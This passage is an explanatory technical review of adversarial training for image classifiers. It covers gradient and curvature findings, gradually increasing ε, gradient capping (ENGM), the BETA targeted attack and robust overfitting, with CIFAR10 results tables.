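For stochastic gradient descent with a suitable constant learning rate, they also show that the long-run probability that the gradient of φ is longer than Cεb is at most 4/(C² − 2C + 4), for C ≥ 2. This bound is 1/3 for C = 4 and about 5% for C = 10. They conclude that gradients do not vanish when there is an adversary, but the theorem only limits how often large gradients occur and does not show that any occur. Gradients can stay large near a minimum, though, as in the example of |θ|.

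Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with ε between 0 and 8/255. During the first 2,000 updates, larger values of ε gave smaller gradients, the parameters moved more slowly, and the training error took longer to fall. During the last 2,000, the gradient was almost zero for ε = 0 and grew with ε, which they interpret as the network still bouncing around. However, they measured gradients on random batches. If the network has not fitted every example, these gradients stay non-zero even at a stationary point of the average loss, whether or not the loss has kinks.

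The slow start has a convex counterpart. For linear classifiers, Liu and colleagues prove that once ε is large enough, the zero weight vector minimises the robust loss, so the best model ignores the input. They also find that robust training of narrow ReLU networks can leave every unit in a layer inactive, which makes the output constant and stops gradients from reaching earlier layers. This could also explain why the small networks predicted a single class. Pruning a large robust network can produce a small robust one, so small networks may have good parameters that training from scratch fails to find.

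Liu and colleagues found that the 20 largest eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix at the end of training all increased with ε. This appears to contradict the lower sharpness that Feng and Paudice measured, but the experiments differ in many ways. Liu and colleagues used cross-entropy, whose second derivative in the output scores vanishes as predictions become confident. A network trained without an adversary makes more confident predictions, which could at least partly explain its flatter minimum.

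Liu and colleagues tested more directly how the perturbations change when the parameters move. They shifted the parameters of a trained network by equal amounts in opposite directions and compared the perturbations that PGD found at the two points. Along random directions, the perturbations remained similar. Along the direction of highest curvature, they became much less similar and the robust error rose sharply. This supports the idea that switches between worst-case inputs make the loss steep, although a fast but continuous movement of the maximiser would produce the same result. The similarity along random directions is surprising, because Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from different starts ended at perturbations almost at right angles to each other. The two results could be compatible if each pair of attacks shared a random start.

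Only one of Liu and colleagues' measurements tests for something that convexity would rule out. They looked for paths between the parameters of two separately trained robust networks and found that these had to cross regions of higher loss. The robust networks were less well connected than networks trained without an adversary. If φ were convex, the loss on the straight line between two solutions could never exceed the higher of their two losses.

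### Gradual increases in ε

To ease the early phase of training, Liu and colleagues start with a small ε and raise it to the target linearly or along a cosine curve. In a second version, they restart this schedule and the learning rate twice, then combine the predictions of the three networks saved during training. The table shows error rates in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR10. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

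| Final model and test | Constant ε | Cosine | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, clean images | 18.6 | 18.4 | 18.6 |
| One network, AutoPGD | 57.3 | 56.2 | 55.7 |
| Three networks, clean images | 21.0 | 19.9 | 20.3 |
| Three networks, AutoPGD | 50.3 | 49.7 | 49.7 |

Combining networks lowered the robust error by six or seven points, far more than the schedule did. Liu and colleagues report that their schedules beat a constant ε in all cases, but for VGG, another convolutional network, the cosine schedule did slightly worse under one version of AutoPGD (58.9% against 58.7%). Gradual schedules helped most clearly on MNIST with ε = 0.4, where they worked over a wider range of learning rates. A schedule changes the problem the network solves early in training, so several explanations fit its success, including the constant-classifier solution that also occurs in linear models.

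### Gradient variance and capped updates

Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, measured gradients separately for each example. The table shows averages over ResNet-18's training on CIFAR10.

| ε (× 1/255) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gradient length | 4.3 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 10.0 | 14.2 |
| Gradient variance | 118 | 119 | 122 | 142 | 185 | 254 |

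The variance hardly changes up to ε = 4/255 and then more than doubles by 10/255. After a cut in the learning rate, both quantities fell in ordinary training but rose in robust training. High variance slows stochastic gradient descent on smooth functions and on convex ones, so this finding concerns noise in the outer step rather than the lack of convexity.

Dabouei and colleagues responded with ENGM, a method that shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a fixed limit before averaging over the batch. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.8% to 49.2%. Because the method needs a separate gradient for each example, an iteration took 5.06 seconds instead of 0.60. A faster version, which estimates the lengths of these gradients from the input gradients, took 0.75 seconds and reached 48.1%.

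Their own comparison casts doubt on variance as the full explanation. A variant that gave every example's gradient the same length, which also bounds the variance, scored 46.5% under AutoAttack, slightly below the standard optimiser. The cap only shortens large gradients, while this variant also lengthens small ones, so the cap's benefit may come from limiting the influence of the hardest examples.

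### When a lower robust loss guarantees robustness

Cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. If φ is below ln 2, about 0.69, then p exceeds one half at every allowed shift, and no attack within S can change the prediction. The share of training examples whose prediction an adversary can change is therefore at most the average φ divided by 0.69. An average robust loss of 0.1 would guarantee at least about 86% robust accuracy on the training set. This bound requires the true φ, not the loss an attack found, and it guarantees nothing once the average reaches 0.69.

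A higher cross-entropy loss does not always mean a wrong prediction. This point is central to the paper by Cevher and his co-authors that has the same title as his Warwick talk. An attack that maximises cross-entropy maximises an upper bound on the classification error, so even an attack that finds the exact maximum can miss an error that exists.

One example uses a linear classifier with three classes and allows shifts of Euclidean length up to 0.8. The scores at an input (x₁, x₂) are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, and the input is (0, −1), with the first class correct. The shift that maximises cross-entropy is (0, 0.8). It changes the scores to 0.2, 0 and 0, so the loss is 0.97 but the prediction is still right. The shift (0.57, 0.57) gives a lower loss, 0.92, but changes the scores to 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the prediction is wrong. Cross-entropy is higher for the first shift because both wrong classes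 remain fairly likely, whereas an error requires only one of them to score higher than the correct class.

The problem occurs even though cross-entropy is convex in this model's parameters and the attack is exact, so convexity would not solve it. It cannot occur with two classes, because the loss then rises whenever the wrong class gains on the right one. The paper's claim that training on cross-entropy perturbations does not guarantee any improvement in robustness is too strong, since a sufficiently low φ does guarantee it. But the objection does apply to CIFAR10 networks that misclassify half of all attacked test images.

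### BETA

Their alternative, BETA (best targeted attack), gives the adversary a different objective from the learner.

1. For each wrong class j, run gradient ascent on the margin, the score of class j minus the score of the correct class, and keep the shift inside S.
2. Among the resulting shifts, choose the one with the largest margin.
3. Take the outer step on the cross-entropy at that shift.

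If the search in step 1 is exact, the largest margin is positive whenever some allowed shift makes a wrong class score highest. Maximising a margin over S is still non-concave, and the Max-Cut argument applies directly.

The next table compares ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR10 with ε = 8/255. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent at the best checkpoint, then at the last. The final column gives the lowest result from five attacks: the fast gradient sign method, PGD with 10 and 40 steps, BETA and AutoPGD.

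| Training | Clean images | 10-step PGD | AutoPGD | Lowest of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 / 83.2 | 46.7 / 39.9 | 44.4 / 42.6 | 43.6 / 39.5 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.0 / 86.7 | 44.0 / 43.2 | 41.4 / 41.0 | 41.4 / 41.0 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 / 85.3 | 45.7 / 45.4 | 44.3 / 44.1 | 44.3 / 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 / 81.7 | 50.0 / 48.7 | 45.3 / 45.3 | 45.3 / 45.3 |

With the same number of steps, BETA and PGD training perform nearly equally at the best checkpoint, and BETA is clearly better at the last. But BETA runs nine separate searches when there are ten classes, so ten steps take 90 input gradients per example instead of 10, and the PGD baseline had no extra restarts to make up the difference.

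BETA's accuracy figures for nine leading trained networks were within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times faster. The most robust network, a large WideResNet from 2023, kept 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported under 20-step PGD in 2017. Seven of the nine came from papers on data augmentation or generated training images, so much of the progress up to 2023 may be due more to data than to better treatment of the min-max problem.

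### Robust overfitting and its possible causes

The PGD row of the table shows robust overfitting. In these runs, robust accuracy on test images peaked just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then declined. Accuracy under 10-step PGD dropped by 6.8 points, while accuracy on clean images barely changed. The size of the effect depends on the attack. Under AutoPGD the drop was only 1.7 points, but AutoPGD missed errors in the last network that 40-step PGD found.

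Cevher and his co-authors attribute robust overfitting to the cross-entropy attack, since BETA training almost eliminates it. Dabouei and colleagues attribute much of it to fluctuating gradients, because capping the gradients with ENGM has a similar effect. With the standard optimiser, accuracy under a 20-step attack fell from 50.9% at the best checkpoint to 44.2% at the last. For ENGM they print 53.0% and 52.8%, but they also report a relative decline of 3.9%, which would put the last figure at 51.0%.

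The two experiments weaken both explanations. ENGM reduced overfitting while its attack still maximised cross-entropy, so the choice of attack loss cannot be the only cause. BETA reduced it without capping gradients, so a cap is not necessary. Fu and Wang's account of very wide networks offers a third mechanism, and both interventions might work by slowing the fit to individual training examples, but neither study isolates this effect. Convexity of the training loss would not show which explanation is right, because it constrains the path to a minimum on the training images, not how the network at that minimum performs on new ones.
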